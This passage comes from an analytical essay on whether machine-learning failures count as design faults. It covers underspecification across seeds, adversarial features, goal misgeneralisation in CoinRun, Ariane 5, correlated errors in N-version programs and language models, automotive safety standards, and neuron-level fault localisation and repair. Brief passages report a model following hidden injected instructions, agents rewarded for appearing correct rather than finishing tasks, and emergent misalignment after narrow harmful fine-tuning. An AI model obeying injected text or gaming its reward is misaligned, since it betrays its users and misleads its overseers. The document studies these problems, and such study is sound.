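D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in real networks by training one image network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. On ordinary test photos the 50 networks performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photos did not predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger network that was first trained on 300 million other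 images did far better on pixelated photos, averaging 55.5%, but its scores still varied several times more between runs on those photos than on ordinary ones.

The team found similar differences in ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could not have told from the standard test which copy to choose. The team also trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 adapted models were about equally good at the task. But they also linked professions to men or women, and the correlation between those links and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. BERT is small by today's standards, and repeating the experiment on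 a leading model would mean paying for its training many times over.

Underspecification complicates what the first section said about voting, because networks trained from different seeds, unlike identical copies, do not always fail together. A vote among three such networks would catch some errors but miss many others. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around unreliable models, warns that models trained on the same data tend to share their mistakes. The ImageNet experiment allows a rough check. On ObjectNet, a set of photos that show everyday objects in unusual settings, the 50 networks were right 25.9% of the time on average, and two of them disagreed on 50.9% of the photos. The two therefore agreed on 49.1%, and since they can't both have been right on more than 25.9%, they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Independent errors would almost never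 coincide, because there are hundreds of wrong answers to choose from.

### Fragile features

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Researchers first tended to attribute these errors to quirks of the mathematics or too little data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of them come from patterns that are real and useful but easy to disturb.

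A pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose photos have 3,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than some middle value in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs, with random variation of 0.2 from photo to photo. A single pixel is almost useless for telling them apart, but a classifier that adds up all 3,000 differences gets an average total of +30 for cats and −30 for dogs. If the pixels vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √3,000, or about 11, so its sign identifies the animal 99.7% of the time. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02, a tenth of the normal variation, lowers the total by 60. The classifier then labels 99.7% of the darkened cat pictures as dogs.

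Ilyas and colleagues write this distinction as two conditions. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training uses only the first condition.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as dogs and ships. The team took each training photo, picked a different class at random as a target, and altered the photo slightly until an ordinary network put it in the target class. They relabelled the photo with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photos with random labels. They trained a fresh network on it and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels. The network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

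In a harder version, the original class determined the target label, so all the dogs, for example, were labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would systematically misclassify the normal test images. The new network still scored 43.7% on that test, so the invisible alterations must have contained information that also helps to classify real photos.

The result doesn't cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues note that other researchers have constructed some that don't use such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Both explanations are compatible with a network whose parts all work. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that the fragile features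 also help the network with natural data, so they are more than noise it memorised from one training set.

Fragile features also weaken redundancy, because networks of different designs can learn the same ones, and an alteration made to fool one network often fools others. Training against such attacks helps, but the National Academies reported that by 2025 the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard test, was not much above 70%.

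The closest everyday problem for language-model agents is the hidden instruction, which Qwen3.6 sometimes followed even without a hardware fault. The mechanism may well differ from that of a hardware fault, since a hidden instruction is ordinary readable text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes AgentDojo, a test environment that measures whether such text changes a task's outcome or breaches security.

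### Competence with the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The game keeps generating new levels, so an agent can't memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

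The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the agents had learned to go right.

Other goals could explain the same behaviour, such as reaching the wall behind the coin. To test this, the team made the wall permeable, and the agents ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of one agent had learned different stand-ins for the coin. In a maze game, the team trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong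 until someone specified which feature they meant.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal test checks whether an agent's path through the game is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions. If the goal explanation fits better but the reward is low, the agent is competently doing the wrong thing. The test worked well in a small grid world, where it gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impossible for large environments.

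Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the agent earned points for collecting the coin, so it got none when it ran past. Reward misspecification is a different mistake, in which the reward itself is wrong. If the designers had given 10 points for reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always there in training, the agent would still have run past the coin but received all 10 points.

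| What went wrong | What the agent does when the coin moves | Reward it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | Gets stuck or dies | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Runs skilfully past the coin | Low |
| Misspecified reward | Runs skilfully past the coin | High |

If the reward is right, a drop in reward during use will reveal the problem, provided somebody is still measuring it. Measuring a wrong reward won't reveal the problem, because the figures will look excellent. A wrong reward has to be rewritten, whereas goal misgeneralisation can be reduced by changing the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels.

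*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a remedy that changes the training objective. Suppose one level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere else. An agent that always runs right, and misses the coin on that level, earns 9.99 points on average out of a possible 10. Training for a high average provides almost no incentive to correct this. Regret is the difference between what an agent earns on a level and the most it could have earned there. The agent's regret on the odd level is 10, so training that minimises the largest expected regret would reject it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training maximises the average and impossible when it minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world tests, practical methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution. The method also requires that the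 training program can produce the odd level, so it doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to include.

Language models are harder to sort into these categories because their developers can rarely state the goal as plainly as ten points for a coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes. The model may have learned to be helpful in general when its developers wanted something narrower, though the paper calls this example speculative. The paper also explains why greater ability may not help. If an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions, better predictions will lead to fewer mistakes in carrying out its plans, but they will also make it better at reaching the wrong results if it judges results in a biased way.

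*Trustworthy Agentic AI* points to feedback that rewards today's agents for appearing correct rather than for finishing the task, which is a misspecified reward. Over a long task, a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices. One proposed safeguard is to score each step of a model's reasoning separately. The evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step on its own. That evidence does not show that the method would catch an agent that takes sound steps toward a wrong goal.

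Researchers have better evidence that language models generalise from training in unexpected ways. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as harmful advice, can make it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. As in the CoinRun result, training on a narrow set of cases shaped behaviour far outside it. But these training examples were themselves bad, whereas the CoinRun agents received the right reward throughout. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

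### Correct relative to what?

The argument against fault injection is that in failures like these the network correctly executes its weights. Write M(x) for the machine's output on an input x, f_w(x) for the output that the weights w specify, and g(x) for the answer that the developers want. Execution is correct if M(x) = f_w(x), and the system does its job if M(x) = g(x). Anyone with a second machine can check the first equation for any input by repeating the calculation. Checking the second requires knowing g(x), which nobody has written down for most inputs.

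Correct execution of this kind is a low standard, since a network with random weights meets it too. A network with a flipped bit in its stored weights also meets it if w means the weights now in memory, because the processor correctly computes what the damaged weights specify. For the argument to hold, w must therefore mean the weights that training produced. Those weights are a sensible baseline for finding hardware faults, but training could easily have produced others. Each of the 50 ResNet-50 networks executed its own weights correctly, but each would have supplied a different golden run for the pixelated photos, and the first equation doesn't determine which of them is right.

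Training data give some information about g, but not enough. The National Academies observe that data specify how a learned component should function, but that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. In the snow example, the data are worse than incomplete, since 98% of the photos support a rule that the developers would reject if they knew of it.

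Developers also have to decide what g is. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers often call a correlation spurious when a model relies on features that its developers consider irrelevant. In the bird photos, for example, the background is assumed to be irrelevant to identifying a bird. That is reasonable when testing whether a network recognises birds by their appearance, but a birdwatcher who wants the most likely name for a blurred shape on a lake would want the program to take the lake into account.

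Safety standards contain the same ambiguity. The National Academies describe ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, as covering systems that "operate as intended" but face situations beyond their capabilities. The bear-or-dog classifier operates as built, but nobody intended it to look for snow. Whether the snow rule is a design fault depends on how broadly "fault" is defined.

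## Are these failures design faults, or failures without a fault?

Dependability researchers can reply that the snow rule is nothing new. Software doesn't wear out, so a program that gives a wrong result for some input today would have given the same wrong result when it was new, on a computer in perfect condition. Engineers have always called the mistake in such a program a fault. By that usage the snow rule is a design fault, even though the classifier learned it from photographs and no programmer wrote it.

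The 2004 taxonomy supports this reply. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight properties, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, whether it affects hardware or software, and whether anybody meant harm. That allows 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Only five of the 31 are natural faults, such as wear or radiation damage, and people cause the rest, sometimes by omission.

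The taxonomy also covers a system that meets its written specification but still gives users an unacceptable result. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, so in this case they place the fault in the specification. They call the input that makes a dormant fault active its activation pattern. In the bear-or-dog classifier, the snow rule does no harm as long as bears stand in snow and dogs don't, but a bear on grass activates it. The CoinRun agents' habit of going right was also dormant until the researchers moved the coin. A hidden instruction fits the taxonomy too, as an external fault that does harm only because the system has an internal weakness.

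The classification also covers reasonable decisions that turn out badly. A team might photograph all its bears in winter because a second trip would cost too much. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a deliberate fault without malice, and note that developers often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has failed. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially the same definition of a fault for learned components. Its working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF.

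Under a definition this broad, almost every failure has a fault, because somebody can name a cause for it. A more informative question is whether learned models fail the way systems with design faults do.

### Random and systematic failures

Khlaaf's case against hardware methods rests on the difference between random failures, such as a relay wearing out, and systematic failures, which design faults cause. A systematic failure can be rare and hard to predict. Khlaaf gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. The program might run for months before this happens, but replacing the computer won't fix the fault.

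Nobody can look up a failure rate for a design fault as they can for a relay. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as though software failed at random, and thinks the attempt distracts from the design problems that cause harm. Examining a system part by part also misses failures caused by interactions between parts that each work.

AI failures could still be caused by faults. Khlaaf counts them as systematic failures and so agrees with the dependability researchers about the kind of cause, but rejects the methods hardware engineers use to look for it.

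### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the accident to the conversion of one number (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The rocket carried two units that measured its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was a backup. Each unit converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where the conversion had caused no trouble. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster after launch, and the number became too large to fit. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required for any such error.

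The main computer couldn't switch to the backup, because the backup had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The active unit was by then sending a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

No part had broken before the shutdown, which the Board describes as the loss of "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The calculation that caused it had no purpose in flight. It aligned the units before launch and ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because of an old Ariane 4 requirement for restarting a countdown halted at a late stage, a feature that operators had used once, in 1989.

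The engineers had identified seven variables that might grow too large for conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody seems to have checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' requirements.

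Shutting down on any error makes sense if errors come from random hardware failures, since the backup will probably still work. The Board found a bias toward random failures throughout the rocket's development, which makes the accident an example of what Khlaaf warns about. The Board also criticised the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it is faulty until shown to be correct.

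The tests before the flight had the same weakness. Engineers simulated many complete flights, including some with equipment failures and recovery from them, but used software stand-ins for the two units. A test that disabled one real unit would probably have shown the backup taking over as planned. The Board concluded that engineers would have exposed the problem if they had fed a working unit simulated acceleration signals from the predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation.

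Ariane 5 is therefore a close precedent for the bear-or-dog classifier. The software worked in the surroundings its designers had in mind, and then somebody moved it to new surroundings without checking an assumption it depended on. The accident also shows how much judgement goes into naming a fault. The Board listed the unprotected conversion and the order to shut down among the causes. Hatanaka, in *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems*, objects that the Board stopped too early and neglected management, organisational structure and culture.

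### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

If identical copies fail together, one remedy is to use different programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter compares the results. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two such programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently, as the three units behind a voter must.

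Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide, from simulated radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a separate, heavily tested program. This standard came from outside the programs under test, unlike a golden run.

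The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99.03% of cases. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability that none fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢ · P₀ / (1 − pᵢ).

The remainder, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more programs fail together. With the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured, this formula predicts about 126 such cases in a million. They found 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

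The excess is even larger for some pairs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice (0.002297 × 0.000936 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2.15), but they did so 325 times. A system that failed only when both programs did would still have been more reliable than either alone, but multiplying their failure rates would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 150.

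The programmers had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with unlimited precision but can give different results with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get the same parts wrong.

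The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that an N-version system may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that the technique is useless.

Knight and Leveson's figures also qualify Khlaaf's point about rates. Testers can measure how often a program with a design fault fails, but the rate depends on the inputs as well as the program. The worst program failed 9,656 times in a million on the radar echoes they generated, and a different mixture of echoes would have produced a different rate.

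### Language models with the same wrong answers

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of the same program. Language models have made code much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions again. How much this improves reliability depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

Language models often make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one collection of tests, two related Meta models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions, which is unsurprising because one probably builds on the other. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they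 both missed, and they both missed about 22% of the whole test. Errors were also more alike among accurate models than among weak ones, so picking better models for a vote may make their errors less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures how this affects a majority vote. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting did not always select it. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

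Beating the best single model is a demanding test, since nobody knows for certain beforehand which model that will be. Shared wrong answers also don't prove that the models have the same internal flaw, because some questions contain a plausible wrong option that many models would choose however different their training. Knight and Leveson faced the same ambiguity, and observed that it matters to someone running the system that two programs fail on the same input, but not why they do.

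In this respect, learned models behave much as dependability researchers would expect of systems with design faults. Identical copies fail together, and different versions fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Avižienis and colleagues had already concluded that, in conventional systems, identical channels work against physical faults, but a development fault that a given input reliably activates calls for separate designs. The experiments suggest that separate designs are only a partial remedy.

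### Malfunction and insufficiency

Car makers have to classify these failures because different safety standards require different analyses. The main standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, it defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. The cause of the malfunction may be a random hardware fault or a systematic fault such as a software bug.

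Koopman and Widen point out that this approach implicitly treats a system as safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. They mention a driving system that its makers programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. It did what its designers intended but broke traffic law, and a safety recall followed.

ISO 21448 fills part of this gap by covering hazards that result from a functional insufficiency, which is either an inadequate specification or a limit of technical performance. A triggering condition is a set of circumstances that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give examples from automatic braking. The specification is insufficient if engineers choose a detector whose range is too short for the roads where the car will drive, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles.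 Bad weather or an unusual-looking obstacle can be the triggering condition.

Neither standard gives much guidance on training data or on models that engineers cannot inspect line by line. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, complements the other two. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model, while ISO 26262 still covers ordinary components, even those that prepare the model's inputs. ISO 21448 also applies to functions that depend on complex sensors, such as cameras or radar.

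| Standard | Main concern | Example in an automatic braking system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunction | A programming mistake blocks the command to brake |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiency with a triggering condition | The camera can't make out a parked lorry in heavy rain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and insufficiencies of AI models | The training pictures include too few people in wheelchairs |

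Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a model that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, to uncontrolled self-heating of the battery. They therefore pair the model with a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's output. Engineers can develop the monitor by the established rules. For the model, they also have to show that the training data are representative and that the conditions under which the data were collected still hold years later. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous error, safety still depends partly on the model.

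### More than a dormant fault?

A functional insufficiency with a triggering condition closely resembles a dormant fault with an activation pattern. For example, a car's detector might often fail to recognise people carrying large objects.

| The 2004 taxonomy | ISO 21448 | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant fault | Functional insufficiency | The detector is poor at recognising people who are carrying large objects |
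| Activation pattern | Triggering condition | Somebody carrying a mattress steps into the road |
| Error | Output error of a component | The car's list of nearby objects contains no pedestrian |
| Failure | Hazardous behaviour | The car doesn't brake |

Each column describes a weakness that was already present and a situation that brings it out. The newer vocabulary adds little to the explanation of causes, but it distinguishes some things that the word "fault" tends to lump together.

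One distinction is between a mistake and a limit. Koopman and Widen observe that no sensor has infinite range and that not every radar pulse produces an echo. Avižienis and colleagues could classify the choice of a particular radar as a deliberate development fault. That is reasonable if a better radar was available at a similar price. If the car has the best radar anyone can build, calling its limits a fault seems strained, because no corrected version exists. Engineers have to design around those limits, perhaps by lowering the car's speed in rain.

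Another difference concerns time. A programming mistake that blocks the brakes once is a malfunction, but a detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame may do no harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that the car can often make up for a brief lapse by braking harder afterward, whereas a longer run of missed frames may leave too little distance to stop. They therefore analyse whole sequences of errors.

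The separate category also changes what companies must examine. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception model helps determine which roads are suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering.

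The analysis for ISO 26262 rates such an event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, Abbaspour and colleagues gave it the lowest rating, which requires only ordinary quality management. In their analysis for ISO 21448, they found that injuries were possible and control was limited, so the company must assess the remaining risk. The perception model could cause this hazard without any hardware or software faults as ISO 26262 defines them. They assumed for the example that the remaining risk was too high, so the case illustrates what ISO 21448 requires but does not measure how dangerous the feature is.

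Functional insufficiency seems more useful as an instruction to engineers than as a new kind of cause. Under it, they must look for dangerous situations even when every component meets its requirements. A company that took the 2004 definition of a fault seriously would have had to do the same. But ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunction, so a company could follow it without looking for these situations.

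### Open roads

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers blame AI for too much. They think much of the difficulty comes from the open environment in which automated vehicles drive. Developers can't foresee every situation on a public road, whichever technique they use.

They illustrate this with a car approaching a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car keeps its lane and speed and can't stop in time. In the terms of ISO 21448, the functional insufficiency is the car's inability to predict what hidden pedestrians will do. The specification is insufficient because it omits the possibility that parts of the street are hidden and contain people, and the triggering condition is a person in one of those hidden parts.

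This analysis also applies to a car that follows hand-written rules, which would hit the same pedestrian if its programmers had forgotten about hidden areas. Programmers who notice the omission can add a rule to slow down beside parked vehicles, and developers of a learned system can add labelled hidden areas to the training data. Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers first analyse how the vehicle should behave, without assuming any particular technology, and then turn to the problems that AI adds.

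Those additional problems are real, and Nolte and colleagues list several. Developers have to show that the data cover the possible inputs well enough. Engineers can't follow how the model reaches an answer, and a slight change to an input can greatly change the output.

Open environments explain the hidden pedestrian better than the snow rule. In the street, the developers' description of the world left something out, and a more thorough analysis could have found it. The bear-or-dog classifier's requirement, to tell bears from dogs, had no obvious gap. The developers may well have known that bears also stand on grass, but training still produced a rule that no one had asked for, because that rule scored well on the photos. A programmer writing a bear detector by hand would be very unlikely to make it detect snow instead without noticing. Open environments explain why unexpected inputs arrive,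 but not why a learned model may depend on something its developers never considered.

### Judging an output without a full specification

Calling something a design fault is most useful when engineers can look for it before the system fails. Anyone with Ariane 5's trajectory could have calculated the largest value the conversion would receive and compared it with 32,767. That check requires knowing the limit and the range of inputs, and developers of a learned model often know neither.

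Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that learned components fail the way most ordinary software does, by giving a wrong output for some input. This is true whether the fault lies in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. However, they see a problem in the standard's assumption that engineers can specify a component completely and check each stage of the design against that specification, because a training set is always incomplete.

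The gap is not usually an oversight. Salay and colleagues doubt that anybody can fully define a pedestrian by rules, and suggest that this is why such tasks may require learning from examples. Developers can still write partial specifications. For example, if they specify that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a program can reject any taller detection. That removes some false alarms but won't help the car find a person it has missed.

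For many tasks, people can recognise a wrong answer without a written specification. Anyone who looks at the photo can see that the animal is a bear, and for Avižienis and colleagues that is enough to call the wrong answer a failure. Failures are harder to identify in tasks that have no single right answer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that object detection has a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer for comparison, but that predicting traffic and planning a route through it do not. If a car waits four seconds before joining a roundabout and a careful driver would have waited two, it is unclear whether anything failed. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and this may apply to a large share of a planning model's outputs.

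An output can also be accurate and still dangerous. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) describe a lane-keeping model that correctly measures the distance to a painted line, although road workers have replaced that line with a temporary one. The car then drifts into the neighbouring lane. They note that machine-learning engineers use "error" to mean how far an output is from a label or from the best achievable score, while dependability engineers use it to mean how far the system's state is from the one it should be in. A model can have almost no error in the first sense and still steer the car into an accident. Khlaaf similarly distinguishes making a system safe from making it do what its developers want, because a system that meets their intentions can still harm people.

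Developers also expect a learned model to be wrong some of the time, whereas a programmer who finds a bug normally fixes it. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues allows for this too. Each wrong answer is a service failure, but a dependability failure occurs only when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable in a given environment.

By that measure, the same classifier can be dependable in one place and not in another. Suppose its users accept five wrong answers in a hundred. The snow rule meets that limit where the training photos come from, but not at the edge of town. For somebody who will use the classifier only where the photos come from, the snow rule works even better than the rule based on shape, and it would be odd to call it a fault. It becomes a fault when somebody intends to use the classifier in town. In much the same way, Ariane 4's number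 conversion became a fault when engineers put it in a faster rocket.

The town's users can agree that the classifier has failed and still disagree about what counts as the fault. The Ariane 5 investigators could point to one unprotected conversion in the code and explain how protecting it would have changed the flight. For the classifier, one engineer might blame the winter photo trip, and another might blame the training objective for rewarding reliance on snow. A third might blame the weights that now encode the rule, but would have to say which weights are wrong and what their values should have been.

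## Can a fault be located inside a trained network?

A faulty component has a location, and repairing it ends the failure. When a technician replaces the infusion pump's bad memory cell, the pump stores 12 as 12 again and does everything else as before. A flipped bit in a language model's weights also has a location, and an operator can repair it by restoring the old value from a clean copy.

No such copy exists for the snow rule, so an engineer who blames the classifier's weights would need another way to find the bad ones and choose new values for them. Software researchers have tried to do both by adapting tools that find and fix bugs in ordinary programs.

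### Suspicious neurons

To find a bug, programmers can run many tests and record which lines of the program each test executes. A line that runs often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones is a good place to look. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this idea to neurons, the units of a network that each compute a weighted sum and pass on a result. Every neuron produces an output for every input, so the paper counted a neuron as active only if its output exceeded a chosen threshold.

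Suppose a network gets F inputs wrong and P inputs right, and a certain neuron is active on f of the wrong ones and p of the right ones. DeepFault can score the neuron with any of three formulas from software debugging:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

D* = f³ / (p + F − f)

All three measures give a high score to a neuron that is active mainly when the network is wrong, but they can rank neurons differently. Here are three imaginary neurons in a network that gets 20 pictures wrong and 80 right.

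| Neuron | Active on wrong answers | Active on right answers | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 135 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 100 |
| C | 2 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Tarantula ranks C as the most suspicious, and the other two formulas rank it last.

Eniser and colleagues tried the scores on three small networks that read handwritten digits and three that classify CIFAR-10 photos. They took images that a network classified correctly, altered them slightly to make the most suspicious neurons more active, and checked how many the network still classified correctly. In one digit network, targeting the ten most suspicious neurons lowered accuracy to 20–23%, depending on the formula, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. In one photo network, the Tarantula and Ochiai formulas lowered it to 20% and 16%.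 D* left it at 90%, compared with 79% for random neurons, and across the photo networks it did no better than random choice.

Eniser and colleagues' experiment shows that the suspicious neurons strongly influence wrong answers, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that these neurons have poorly trained weights. A neuron that responds to pointed ears may be very useful for recognising cats, and making it more active in a picture of a dog would still push the network toward "cat". DeepFault changes no weights, so the experiment can't show that correcting these neurons would end the failures.

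The formulas also placed the suspicious neurons in different layers. In one network trained on photos, D* put most of them in the early layers, while Tarantula put them deeper. Eniser and colleagues see limited value in looking for a single defective neuron, because many neurons contribute to each answer.

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore look for suspicious chains of neurons across layers. They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. But they too test their method by altering inputs until the network goes wrong, so the same doubt applies.

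### Changing a few weights

In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) went further and changed the weights. Their tool, Arachne, starts with pictures that a network gets wrong. It selects only from the weights leading into the final layer, because a change in an earlier layer would probably affect more of the network's other answers.

Arachne calculates two numbers for each of these weights. One is the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss on the misclassified pictures would change if the weight changed. The other is the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the value that reaches it, and measures how much the weight contributes to the current output. Arachne shortlists the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each misclassified picture. It then drops any weight that is lower than another on both measures. If three weights have gradients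 of 5, 3 and 2 and impacts of 1, 4 and 3, it drops the third because the second has a higher gradient and a higher impact. About five weights usually remain.

The tool then searches for new values with a method called particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 100 candidate sets of values and repeatedly moves each one toward the best set it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. It scores a set by

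(fixed + 1) / (loss on wrong pictures + 1) + (kept + 1) / (loss on right pictures + 1),

where "fixed" is the number of wrong pictures that the new values correct, and "kept" is the number of pictures, out of 200 that the network used to get right, that it still gets right.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on a CIFAR-10 network whose most common mistake was to call cats dogs. They gave Arachne five misclassified cat pictures at a time and repeated the repair 30 times. On average, the mistake became 27.5% less common in the training photos and 21.3% less common in new ones. They also tested a network that classifies clothing, and compared Arachne with training each network further on the same few pictures. The table gives the average number of answers that changed among 10,000 test pictures.

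| Network and method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, Arachne | 106 | 98 |
| Photos, further training | 549 | 452 |
| Clothing, Arachne | 67 | 89 |
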